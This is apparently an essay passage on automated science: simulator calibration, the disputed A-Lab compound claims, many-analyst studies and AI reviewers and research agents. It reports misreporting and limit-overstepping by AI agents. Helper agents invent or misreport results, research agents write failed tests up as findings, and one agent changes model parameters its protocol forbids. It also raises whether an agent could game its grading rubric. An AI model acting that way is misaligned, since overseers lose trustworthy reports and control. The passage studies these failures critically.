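A setting of 2 with a discrepancy of −0.1x² fits the three measurements exactly, and so does a setting of 1.7 with a discrepancy of 0.3x − 0.1x². Any setting θ fits exactly if the discrepancy is (2 − θ)x − 0.1x².

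If the laboratory drops the discrepancy and uses the simulator alone at x = 10, it will predict 20 or 17, depending on the setting, when the real output is 10. If it keeps the discrepancy, either setting gives the right answer, but only if the laboratory has the correct formula for the discrepancy, which three points can't establish. For example, adding 0.01(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to the discrepancy changes nothing at x = 1, 2 or 3 but raises the prediction at x = 10 from 10 to about 15.

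O'Hagan points out that with unlimited measurements of the same kind, a laboratory would learn the real process exactly over the range it had measured, but it still wouldn't know θ and couldn't predict reliably outside that range.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied a similar machine. Its true efficiency was 0.65 at low effort, and it lost more to friction as the effort increased. O'Hagan reports that when the analysis ignored the discrepancy, 91 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4 gave an estimate of 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. Unlimited data would have given 0.565 with no uncertainty, so collecting more data reduced the uncertainty without correcting the error.

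Kennedy and O'Hagan's method treats the discrepancy as an unknown curve and gives each possible curve a starting probability. For this machine, it predicted outputs accurately within the measured range and gave a suitably wide range of estimates for the efficiency, but still missed the true value. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only after they added realistic information about the discrepancy, namely that it was zero at zero effort, started out flat and then sloped downwards.

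The same kind of knowledge would distinguish between the two settings in the table. If friction can only reduce the output, 1.7 is too low, because that setting requires a positive discrepancy at x = 1 and x = 2. Settings of 2 and above remain possible. If the laboratory also knows that the discrepancy starts out flat, only 2 remains possible.

Without such knowledge, measuring the output at another value of x would not distinguish between the settings, because each setting, together with its discrepancy, predicts the same output at every x. A different kind of measurement might, such as counting the teeth if θ were a gear ratio. If the laboratory only wants the output at x = 10, it doesn't need θ, because it can run the machine at 10.

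Statisticians can also define the best setting in a way that guarantees a single answer. *General Bayesian L² calibration of mathematical models* (2021) points out that the setting Kennedy and O'Hagan's method estimates depends on what the statistician assumes about the discrepancy. It describes Tuo and Wu's alternative, which defines the best setting as the one that minimises the squared difference between the simulator and reality. For the machine in the table, this gives about 1.78 over the range 0 to 3 and 1.25 over the range 0 to 10. Each value might be a sensible way to tune the simulator for its range, but the machine's actual efficiency at low effort is 2.

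### Searching for the best score

A loop that searches for the best simulated score also selects for the simulator's errors. Suppose a loop uses the simulator in the table with a setting of 2 and can choose any effort up to 20. The simulated output keeps rising with effort, so the loop chooses 20, where the simulator predicts an output of 40. The real output at 20 is zero, while choosing an effort at random would have given an average real output of 6.7.

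Errors that average out to zero also make the top-scoring candidates look better than they are. Suppose the candidates' real merits follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator adds a random error with the same spread. On average, half of a high score is merit and half is error. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates will typically score about 4.6 and have a real merit of about 2.3. The best-scoring of a million will score about 6.9 and have a real merit of about 3.4. The larger search finds a better candidate, but the score exaggerates its merit by more.

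The problem can be worse when a program designs candidates instead of choosing them from a list, because it can gradually build in whatever the simulator overrates. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, discusses this risk in BindCraft, a system that designs proteins to bind to a chosen target. BindCraft uses the structure-prediction program AlphaFold2 both to guide its designs and to score them, so the designs may suit AlphaFold2's scoring better than they suit the target. Ding says the BindCraft researchers also found a substantial proportion of false positives when they screened candidates with AlphaFold3, but he gives no percentage.

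The percentage of designs confirmed in one project would be hard to apply to another. A laboratory that tests only its ten highest-scoring designs will probably confirm a larger share than one that tests its top thousand, even if both use the same simulator.

Some simulators are good enough to guide a search. Ding cites researchers who optimised optical devices through electromagnetic simulations before making them, and others who trained a program in simulation, then used it to control plasma in a real fusion device. He also cites chemists who optimised reactions directly from measured yields, without needing an accurate simulation. An unreliable simulator may not even save money, because bad information from cheap tests can raise the total cost of a search. Duraisamy similarly warns that exploration by simulation can keep consuming resources long after it stops providing much new information.

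A loop can reduce these errors by testing some candidates physically and using the results to correct the simulator. Ding recommends testing the corrected simulator on experiments that were not used to correct it. He also recommends comparing results between laboratories with different equipment, which can expose a biased instrument.

### Which simulated results to keep

A simulator's mistakes can also persist after the search ends. If a simulator gives a good candidate a low score and the loop records the candidate as a failure, a language model that later reads the record may reject it again. Other programs may then treat that rejection as further evidence against the candidate, although nobody has tested it in a laboratory.

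Ding therefore proposes that, in fields where computational methods are still immature, a system should not store simulated intermediate results in its long-term memory by default. If someone needs them later, a better simulator may produce more reliable ones with fewer resources. He makes an exception for outputs that influenced a decision, which the system should keep with the simulator version and a record of their origin.

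For real experiments, by contrast, he wants to keep the failures as well as the successes. A laboratory can't always repeat an old experiment, since it may have used up the sample. Old failures can also be useful. Ding reports that the conditions recommended by Raccuglia and colleagues' model, which was trained partly on failed experiments, worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that chemists chose.

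The proposal is sensible, but the exception covers more than it seems to. A low score that led the loop to reject a candidate influenced a decision, so the system should keep it, even though this is the kind of score that might mislead a later program. Deleting it would also make it harder to discover that the simulator was rejecting good candidates. How the system labels the result matters more. "Version 3 of the simulator gave this a low score, and nobody has tested it" is much less likely to mislead than "failed".

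The rule also depends on somebody deciding which fields are immature. A program could help by comparing a simulator's past predictions with later measurements, but the comparison will be biased if the laboratory tests only candidates with high scores. The comparison would show how many of those were false positives, but not how many good candidates had scored low. To estimate that, the laboratory would have to test some low-scoring candidates too, ideally a random sample.

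### A person or a measurement?

Duraisamy argues that ambiguous feedback makes human judgement permanently necessary, and he counts simulations as a source of such feedback. He is right that simulations introduce their own biases, but an engineer who has only the three measurements in the table can't tell how the machine behaves at high effort any better than a program can. Either could use knowledge about friction and still be wrong. Running the machine at x = 10 would settle what it does there, whether a person or a program made the prediction.

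Where a laboratory can do the experiment, the main remedy for an ambiguous simulation is a physical measurement, which a program can order. That measurement may be ambiguous too. In Ding's example, an antibody shows no sign of binding to its target, which might mean that it binds weakly, that the cells made very little of it, or that it isn't stable when folded. Measuring the antibody's quantity and stability can help separate these explanations, so the remedy is again more measurement rather than human judgement.

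Sometimes people have to act before anyone can make the measurement, as when they must choose a nuclear waste site without waiting thousands of years to see whether it leaks. A prediction that far ahead depends on knowing how the simulator will go wrong outside the range of its data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging" to learn. It makes sense to ask experts, who may know about processes that the simulator leaves out. But they can't observe its future errors either, and the hydrologists' forecasts were poor over much shorter periods. Even with a perfect account of the uncertainty, people would still have to decide how much risk of a leak is acceptable.

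## Laboratories that interpreted their own results

The A-Lab took a physical measurement of every powder it made, but chemists disagreed for two years about what the powders were. In November 2023 Szymanski and colleagues claimed that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Within months, a group of chemists replied that the lab had made nothing new. In January 2026 *Nature* published a correction that reduced the count to 36 out of 57 and explained that "novel" had only meant new to the lab's software. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes from the controversy that running physical experiments doesn't remove the risk of misinterpreting the results.

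### How the A-Lab read its powders

The A-Lab's software had to identify a powder's crystalline phases from one diffraction pattern. For each target, the researchers trained a separate neural network on the target and known compounds that shared its elements. They gave the software no measured pattern for the target, so it simulated one from the target's computed structure. It also simulated 200 versions of each phase's pattern, with the distortions that impurities, strain and poor crystallinity cause in real measurements.

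The A-Lab checked the network's answer with Rietveld refinement. This method starts with a model of the crystals in the powder, including the size of their repeating unit and the positions of the atoms, and calculates the pattern they should produce. It then adjusts the model to bring the calculated pattern closer to the measured one. The A-Lab's program had learned by trial and error which parts of the model to adjust at each step. Its objective was to minimize the difference between the two patterns.

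Crystallographers usually express that difference as a score called the weighted profile R-factor:

Rwp = √[ Σ wᵢ (observedᵢ − calculatedᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ (observedᵢ)² ]

The sums run over every point in the scan. The weight wᵢ is usually 1 divided by the variance expected from noise, which for X-ray counts is roughly the count itself. A lower score means a closer match, and typical laboratory scores are between 5% and 15%. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (Shin, Bridges and colleagues, 2026) explains that a wrong model can score well and a right one can score worse.

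Suppose, as an invented example, that a scan has 1,000 points and a million counts in total. Noise adds about 1 per point to the upper sum, and the lower sum is the total count, so a perfect model scores √(1,000/1,000,000), or 3.2%. Now suppose the right model gets the shape of the large peaks slightly wrong and is 10% off at 50 points with 10,000 counts each. Each of those points adds 1,000²/10,000, or 100, to the upper sum. Together they add 5,000, and the score rises to 7.7%. A wrong model fits the large peaks but leaves out a small one, missing 300 of the 900 counts at each of ten points. That adds only 1,000 in total, so the wrong model scores 4.5%.

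The small peak might be the only evidence against the wrong model. A crystallographer would see the unexplained peak on the plot, which is why experts inspect the plot before they accept a fit. The score also depends on how long the instrument counts. Four times as many counts would halve the perfect model's score to 1.6% without improving the model.

### The critique

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised doubts about the A-Lab's analysis on social media soon after it appeared. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then joined him for a fuller study, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It examined 43 compounds, the 41 that the A-Lab had claimed plus two that its researchers made afterwards by regrinding and reheating powders by hand.

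The A-Lab had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes (not the same 36 as in the later correction). Leeman and colleagues found at least one serious error in the analysis of 35 of these. The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the calcium iron phosphate whose yield the A-Lab had raised by changing the synthesis route. Leeman's group agreed the A-Lab had made it, but another group had already reported it.

In 18 of the 36 cases, the fit was too poor to support a conclusion. The model for Ba₂ZrSnO₆, for example, left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues got a much better fit with two known compounds and two of the starting ingredients, which suggests that the reaction hadn't finished.

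The most common error, in 24 cases, concerned disorder. In an ordered crystal of magnesium nickel oxide, the magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate positions in a repeating arrangement, while in a disordered crystal they are distributed at random over the same positions. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because the usual calculations can't assign a fraction of an atom to a position. A compound that looks new in that database may therefore be an artificially ordered version of a known disordered compound.

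Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that the researchers reground by hand, shows how chemists can check whether a powder has the predicted structure. If the magnesium and nickel atoms were ordered as predicted, the X-ray pattern should have had an extra peak at about 21°, but the measured pattern didn't have one. The size of the repeating unit also suggested a random mixture of two familiar oxides. The unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so a mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom should be about 4.203 wide, which matches the structure that the A-Lab's researchers fitted. The powder had the right composition but showed no sign of the predicted order, and chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

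Five more of the supposedly new compounds were probably disordered versions of a lead antimony oxide that chemists described in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues found that in eight cases the researchers had replaced the predicted structure with another, usually a disordered version, for the refinement. Three compounds were already in the database of experimental structures. Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets as predicted, and that none of the three was a discovery.

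Their own analysis was limited because they had to reconstruct the measurements from the published graphs, and they didn't claim that their alternative fits were definitive. For most of the compounds, they gave good reasons to doubt the original identification but did not prove what the powder was. They thought that whoever claimed a new material had to prove it, and that a good match wasn't enough if known compounds matched equally well.

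Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, had already replied to Palgrave's first comments. According to Chemistry World (2024), he had no doubt that a person could produce better refinements, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair description of the project, but the errors were not harmless. The A-Lab chose its next recipe based on its reading of the last powder, so a misreading could lead to a poor choice. Fei and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the A-Lab, later warned that automated decision-making may handle wrong readings less well than human experts do.

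### The correction

For the correction, the A-Lab's researchers refitted the original diffraction patterns by hand. They checked whether any known phase other than the target could account for the target's peaks and, where one could, compared the two fits, as Leeman and colleagues had asked. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues report that the platform had reached the right conclusion in 36 of 40 claimed successes and that the other four were inconclusive from diffraction alone. Before the re-analysis, the researchers dropped one compound that they had included in the training data by mistake, which reduced the claimed successes from 41 to 40 and the targets from 58 to 57.

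Reviewers assessed the re-analysis after publication, but the people whose claim was in question did it themselves, using the same measurements. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) notes that the correction therefore does not independently show that the laboratory is reliable.

The critics' count of three is so far below the correction's 36 partly because the two define success differently. The corrected paper counts a target as made if either an ordered or a partly disordered version formed. Leeman and colleagues reject that definition because disorder can change a material's magnetic or catalytic properties. A program could apply either definition, but a diffraction pattern cannot show whether a chemist who wanted the ordered compound should accept the disordered one.

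*When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) tests whether an automated check could have picked out the four inconclusive compounds. The check combines three numbers: the Rwp score, the share of the powder that is not the target, and the share that is an alternative phase. It flagged all four inconclusive compounds and four of the 36 confirmed ones. A check using only Rwp flagged two confirmed compounds and none of the inconclusive ones. A check using only the target's share did as well as the combination.

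On those figures, a very simple rule would have reduced the number of claims that needed rechecking from 40 to eight. But the test was easier than it sounds, because there were only four doubtful compounds to find and the researchers set the threshold using confirmed results from the same laboratory. The A-Lab's own team had also decided which results counted as confirmed, so the test can't show whether the rule would catch mistakes that the team missed.

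People who think human judgement must remain part of the process can point out that the software presented doubtful readings as successes, and that nobody corrected them before outside experts objected. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that a knowledgeable person would have to analyse such data until AI systems learned to handle atoms that share positions. Her claim is therefore about present machines.

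People who think automated checking can suffice can cite the 36 out of 40, if they trust the re-analysis. They can also note that the human experts who re-examined the four inconclusive patterns could not resolve them. Most of the errors have specific remedies, such as comparing each target with its known disordered relatives.

People also took part in the A-Lab's work. They took over when the automatic fit was poor and chose the word "novel", and the journal's reviewers accepted the paper, but their involvement did not prevent the errors. Palgrave and Schoop found the errors because they knew this kind of chemistry well and had no stake in the claim.

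### A rubric instead of a score

Fei and colleagues' later software, Dara, addresses one weakness of the A-Lab's analysis by listing every combination of phases that fits a pattern well. It groups phases whose patterns are nearly identical, including some that differ only slightly in how their atoms are ordered, and reports the whole group. These results could have shown that a known compound fitted the A-Lab's data as well as the target did. But Dara isn't designed to determine which atoms occupy which positions, so it can't settle most of the arguments about disorder.

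*AutoXRD* (2026) argues that programs of this kind rely on fixed rules or blind search, and can't reason about what a subtle misfit means. Shin and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, tried to get a language model to do that reasoning. In their method, AgentBuild, scientists first write a rubric for what a competent analysis must do. They also supply practice samples with reference reports, and recommended procedures. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then analyses the samples by running refinement software and looking at the plots, including close-ups of any region it chooses. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, judges the work and rewrites the first model's instructions and tools between rounds, but can't change the rubric.

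The rubric has 11 parts. Ordinary software checks whether the report gives the right phases, the right amounts and plausible fit scores. The judging model assesses the chemistry, the treatment of uncertainty and how the agent worked, such as whether it inspected the plots and acted on what it saw. To pass a round, the agent must meet the standard on every part for every sample, so a low Rwp can't make up for implausible chemistry.

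After seven rounds, the agent passed on four scans, two of them of a lithium-conducting ceramic that Oak Ridge had scanned for different lengths of time. The researchers then added a four-hour scan of the same ceramic, and the agent failed on it in both remaining rounds. Its fit was plausible, with an Rwp of 5.78%, but it had adjusted parts of the model that the protocol didn't allow it to change. This may not have been a mistake. Shin and colleagues say that a four-hour scan contains enough information to justify a freer fit, and may reveal a weak impurity, but they wanted the agent to recognise this while staying within the protocol. Somebody still has to decide whether the agent was careless or the protocol was too strict, and they can't use the rubric to do so because it contains the protocol.

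The finished agent also analysed three scans that the researchers had held back. It passed on the three-minute and one-hour scans but failed on the ten-minute one, with the lowest marks in the test for phases, amounts and fit scores. Yet in its report the agent had identified the ceramic correctly and discussed the limits of a short scan. Shin and colleagues blame the format of the report, which the checking software couldn't read properly. The automated check's feedback was therefore ambiguous, because a mark of 1 for phase identification could mean that the agent had named the wrong phase or that it had named the right one in the wrong format, and these errors need different repairs.

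AgentBuild shows that scientists can write down much of what they look for in a plot, and that a model can act on it. The demonstration was small, with one construction run and samples that each contained a single known phase. The A-Lab's hardest problem was working out which of several phases were present, and Shin and colleagues say they haven't tested that. They also don't report how often crystallographers would agree with the judging model, and they leave for later whether an agent could learn to exploit the rubric.

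### Who did what in three newer systems

Three AI systems that made news in biology in 2026 divided the work between people and software in different ways. One comes from Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and studies brewer's yeast. According to the university's September announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), the researchers gave the system information about the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with the results of earlier studies. The system used these to pick promising questions, then recommended experiments, evaluated the outcomes and revised its understanding. The laboratory's hardware includes Eve, the drug-screening robot, which the group has updated with language models and automated reasoning.

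FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin, a system of AI agents described in *Nature* in 2026. People gave it a disease to work on, dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages eyesight. Its agents searched the literature, proposed a way to treat the disease and suggested drugs to test on cells. People carried out the experiments, and an agent analysed the data and helped choose the next round. The work led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma.

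Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced on 23 September 2026 that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory and that its agents had made their first discovery. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese edition of an article by James O'Donnell, describes how 950 agents searched DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found a pattern of repeats around a known enzyme, rather than a new enzyme sequence. Anthropic said nobody had described the pattern before and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

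| System | Who chose the question? | Who did the physical work? | Who interpreted the data? | Who confirmed the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | People set the search rules and picked the targets | Robots, with people restocking and clearing faults | Software, with people handling poor fits | The A-Lab's own team, after outside criticism |
| Chalmers yeast system | People chose yeast, and software picked questions about it | An automated laboratory | Software, with people judging the wider significance | The system's own experiments |
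| Robin | People chose the disease, and software chose the approach | People | Software | People at the same organisation, in cells |
| Anthropic's agents | Anthropic chose the field, and agents formed hypotheses | People | Agents found the pattern in sequence data | Anthropic's scientists test the agents' reports, and outside biologists dispute the claim |

The Chalmers system went furthest towards closing the loop, since software both picked the questions and evaluated the answers. According to the announcement, the system "validates" its discoveries, but this means that its own experiments supported them. The announcement doesn't mention another laboratory repeating the work. In it, King says that human scientists remain essential for setting priorities, interpreting the broader significance of results and providing ethical oversight. He and his co-author Ievgeniia Tiukova expect such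 systems to supplement scientists for now, not replace them.

Robin and Anthropic's agents needed people more to run lab tests than to interpret the results. A robot could in principle run the same tests, so this is little evidence that human judgement is necessary. The argument over Anthropic's announcement was mainly about whether the results were important. MIT Technology Review quotes a widely shared post by a biologist who said that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed with the post.

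According to MIT Technology Review, critics also objected that Anthropic had exaggerated the finding and that there was earlier research. If that research had already described the same pattern, the case for calling this a discovery would be much weaker, even if the agents' output about the DNA was all true.

### Would another measurement have settled it?

For some of the A-Lab's compounds, scanning a slightly wider range of angles might have been enough to tell the ordered and disordered versions apart. The main difference between the two versions of MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ is a peak at 9.3°, and the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. If the disordered version had been on its list of candidates, a program could have simulated both, found where they differ and set the instrument to measure there without a person's help.

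Other cases needed a different instrument. The predicted pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate with no calcium in it, so diffraction can hardly show whether any calcium got into the crystal. Measuring the composition of the whole powder wouldn't help either. The robot put calcium and nickel into the crucible in the right proportions, and unless something evaporated, they would still be there whether they had formed one compound or two. An electron microscope that can measure the composition of single grains could show whether the two elements were in the same grain. A program could order that measurement if somebody had connected the microscope to it.

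Order is harder to establish when two elements have similar numbers of electrons, because X-rays barely distinguish them. Leeman and colleagues describe earlier work that used neutron diffraction to detect some ordering in phosphates containing nickel and either zinc or cobalt. Neutron beams come from reactors and large accelerators, so a laboratory couldn't use them on every powder. Leeman and colleagues also suggest X-ray diffraction on single crystals, which gives much clearer structures than powder diffraction does, but the laboratory has to grow a crystal of each product.

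It matters that the new measurement is of a different kind, because repeating the A-Lab's scan would never have revealed a peak below 10°. In their survey of automated laboratories, Xu and colleagues record confirmation by a different physical method separately from repeat or follow-up tests. A test in another laboratory guards against faults in the first laboratory's equipment, but both laboratories may make the same mistake about disorder if they use only powder diffraction.

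In some cases the A-Lab already had the data it needed. Its researchers' published fit for K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ left several peaks unexplained, and all of them matched chromium oxide, a common impurity in this kind of synthesis. Software could improve the analysis of the same scan by comparing the leftover peaks with a database.

Results from the newer systems need other kinds of evidence. Another laboratory could repeat the Chalmers group's yeast experiments, by robot or by hand. Robin's drug improved the behaviour of cells in a dish, but showing that it protects eyesight would take a clinical trial, with consenting patients and doctors responsible for them. Software could analyse the trial data, but it couldn't replace the trial by analysing the cell data more carefully.

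No instrument could have settled the arguments about novelty, because finding out whether a compound is new requires a search of the literature. Many known disordered compounds aren't in the database that the A-Lab's researchers relied on, and a program with wider access might do that search better than a chemist. Likewise, experiments on the enzyme that Anthropic's agents studied could show what it does, but not whether somebody had already described the pattern of repeats around it.

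## Whether people judge research results better than machines

Outside chemists caught errors in the A-Lab's results that its software, the people running it and a journal's reviewers had all missed, so the episode doesn't clearly favour people or programs. Before giving a person the final word on a program's results, a laboratory would want to know how often people get such judgements right. People disagree a good deal in these judgements, even when they all have the same data.

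### Many teams, one set of data

Silberzahn et al. (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, to use the same football data to test whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Each team gave its answer as an odds ratio, where 1 would mean that skin tone made no difference and 2 would mean that dark skin doubled a player's odds of a red card. The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect against dark-skinned players, and the other nine did not.

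The teams had analysed the data in different ways. Their paper, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, counts 21 different combinations of covariates, the other facts that an analysis adjusts for. As an invented example, suppose that defenders get more red cards than strikers and that dark-skinned players are more often defenders. An analyst who adjusts for position compares defenders with defenders and finds a smaller effect of skin colour than one who doesn't. Either could be right, depending on whether the question is how referees treat two similar players or which players are sent off.

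Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) write in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* that the 29-team study seems to have become a standard reference in discussions of social science's low credibility. Its results are a reason not to make one person the final check in an automated research loop. If a program had found a significant effect and the laboratory had asked one of the 29 teams, chosen at random, to confirm it, the team would have agreed 69% of the time. Two randomly chosen teams would have disagreed with each other about significance 44% of the time. So when a program and an expert disagree about data like these, the program isn't necessarily wrong.

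That doesn't show that a program would do better, since it would face the same choices. Running one program 29 times might give more consistent answers, but perhaps only because it made the same questionable choice each time.

In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS), a similar exercise with brain scans. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that seventy teams received scans taken while 108 people made risky decisions. The teams tested nine hypotheses, each about whether a particular part of the brain was active. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* notes that every team used a different pipeline, the series of steps that turns raw scans into an answer.

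The teams disagreed substantially on most of the nine questions. Before answering yes or no, each team produced a map with a number at each point in the brain that measures the evidence for activity there, then applied a threshold. *Go Figure* points out that researchers who cite the disagreement usually don't mention that a large group of teams had strongly correlated maps before they applied their thresholds. If the threshold is 3, a team with a value of 2.9 and another with 3.1 will give opposite answers from nearly identical evidence.

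A laboratory that asks a person only whether to accept a result therefore misses much of what she knows. It would learn more by asking how strong she thinks the evidence is and which choices it depends on. It would also learn more by asking a program these questions, and a program can easily try many pipelines to show how much the answer depends on them. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis, and *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis* applies the idea to maps from 55 of the 70 teams. The method assumes that every pipeline is correct, so it doesn't protect against a mistake that most of them share.

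Experience seems to matter too. Another group gave researchers two datasets from fNIRS, which measures brain activity with near-infrared light, and let them choose how to test a list of hypotheses. The main result is the paper's title, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*. A laboratory that wants a human check should therefore consider how experienced the checker is.

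### Automated reviewers

Peer review is the nearest thing science has to a routine final check, and reviewers are inconsistent too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The two figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 25, then each has accepted 12 or 13 that the other rejected, about half of its total.

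*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer built as part of a system called The AI Scientist. A language model writes five reviews of a paper, then reads all five and decides whether to accept it. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tested it separately on papers from 2025, which the model couldn't have seen in training. To compare it with human reviewers, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

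| Judge | Accepted papers that the conference rejected | Rejected papers that the conference accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (NeurIPS) | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for papers the conference accepted and one for papers it rejected. The automated reviewer and human reviewers scored about the same on this measure, though they were tested on different papers. The automated reviewer erred mostly by accepting papers the conference had rejected, while people erred more often by rejecting papers it had accepted. If a conference received 100 papers and accepted 32, then at the 2025 rates the automated reviewer would accept 27 of those 32 and 35 of the other 68. Human reviewers would accept 15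 of the 32 and 12 of the 68. In a research loop, where an accepted result becomes the starting point for the next experiment, accepting half of the weak results could do more harm than missing some good ones.

These percentages measure how often a judge agrees with a conference, not how often the judge is right. Suppose that 50 papers out of 100 are sound, and that a conference accepts 40 of the sound ones and 10 of the others. A judge who knew which papers were sound would agree with the conference on only 80, while one who had learned to imitate the committee's tastes could agree on all 100, including the 10 unsound papers it accepted. Reviewers also care about originality and clear writing, and Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line. A proof checker does verify every line, but it can't tell whether a result is important.

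Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's own papers to an ICLR workshop, where the human reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, high enough that the organisers would probably have accepted it. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and people had picked the most promising work at each stage. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

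They also report that the system's papers improve with newer underlying models. The automated reviewer produced the scores behind that claim, so the claim depends on whether it scores AI-written papers fairly.

Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, give a reason to doubt that machines judge research better than people. They collected 70 one-page research proposals from 35 student teams, who each wrote a first version and revised it a week later. Some teams worked with generative AI and others with people only. Human reviewers and four language models then scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on qualities such as novelty and feasibility. The human reviewers gave both groups of proposals the same average score, 3.6. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 3.90 to the proposals written with AI and 3.76 to the rest. The gap was widest on breadth of application, where GPT-4.1 scored the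 AI-assisted proposals higher and the human reviewers scored the others slightly higher.

This is only suggestive evidence of bias. Chen and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1 for bias, and in their simplest test, the difference between its preference and the people's was not quite significant (p = 0.059). That test also counts two drafts by the same team as separate proposals. Both kinds of team worked on the same question in only one case out of 20, so GPT-4.1 may have preferred some of the questions to others. If the bias is real, though, in a loop where one model writes proposals and a similar model judges them, the judging model will tend to favor those proposals.

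The study also shows that a judge can give sensible scores without being able to tell good work from bad. GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the human panel's average than a typical reviewer's were, with an average error of 0.48 points against 0.57. Yet it picked the same best proposal as the panel for only 55% of the questions, while individual reviewers did so for 70%. (Each reviewer's own ranking was part of the panel's average, which gave people an advantage.) Another model, Qwen 2.5, had an average error of 0.58, but its rankings had almost no relation to the panel's. If a panel gives three proposals 3, 3.5 and 4, for example, a judge that gives them all 3.5 is off by only 0.33 on average, but its scores can't help anyone choose between them.

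Nobody carried out the students' proposals, so the panel may have been wrong too. Ding and colleagues describe two experiments by Si and colleagues. In the first, blind reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In the second, Si and colleagues had ideas from both sources carried out, and those rated highly for novelty did not live up to their ratings. Rating an idea partly means predicting how the research will turn out, and these predictions were poor.

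### Judging finished research

Kirgis and colleagues compared human and automated judges on whole projects, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with its own computers and $3,000 for model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

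The graders rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, from reviewing the literature to repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, and had started from hypotheses much like the researchers' own. But they tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and wrote up the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no good detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called "a huge leap".

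The automated reviews were better than this might suggest. Each agent could send its draft to another model, which saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the same faults as the people. For example, its review and the human expert's both criticised the agent's hand-picking of the traits it studied. But the model was more lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject", and it listed the serious faults among many small ones. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

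The automated reviewer could often identify faults, but the agents didn't work out which ones were fatal or what to do about them. Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about the reviewer's success because both papers were bad, and a program that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Testing whether the reviewer can recognise good research would require some good papers.

Other automated checks worked well. The main agents were instructed to double-check their helpers' work, and five times they caught a helper inventing or misreporting results. When a late experiment seemed to overturn its conclusion, one agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results to make their papers look better.

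Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators, who were experts in the field, to forecast the results. The median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of writing a paper that deserved at least a weak accept. If that forecast was right, two rejections would happen about half the time, so they are little evidence for or against it. Ten of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. But most were wrong about two other failures. Nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and seven of 11 expected them to cherry-pick results.

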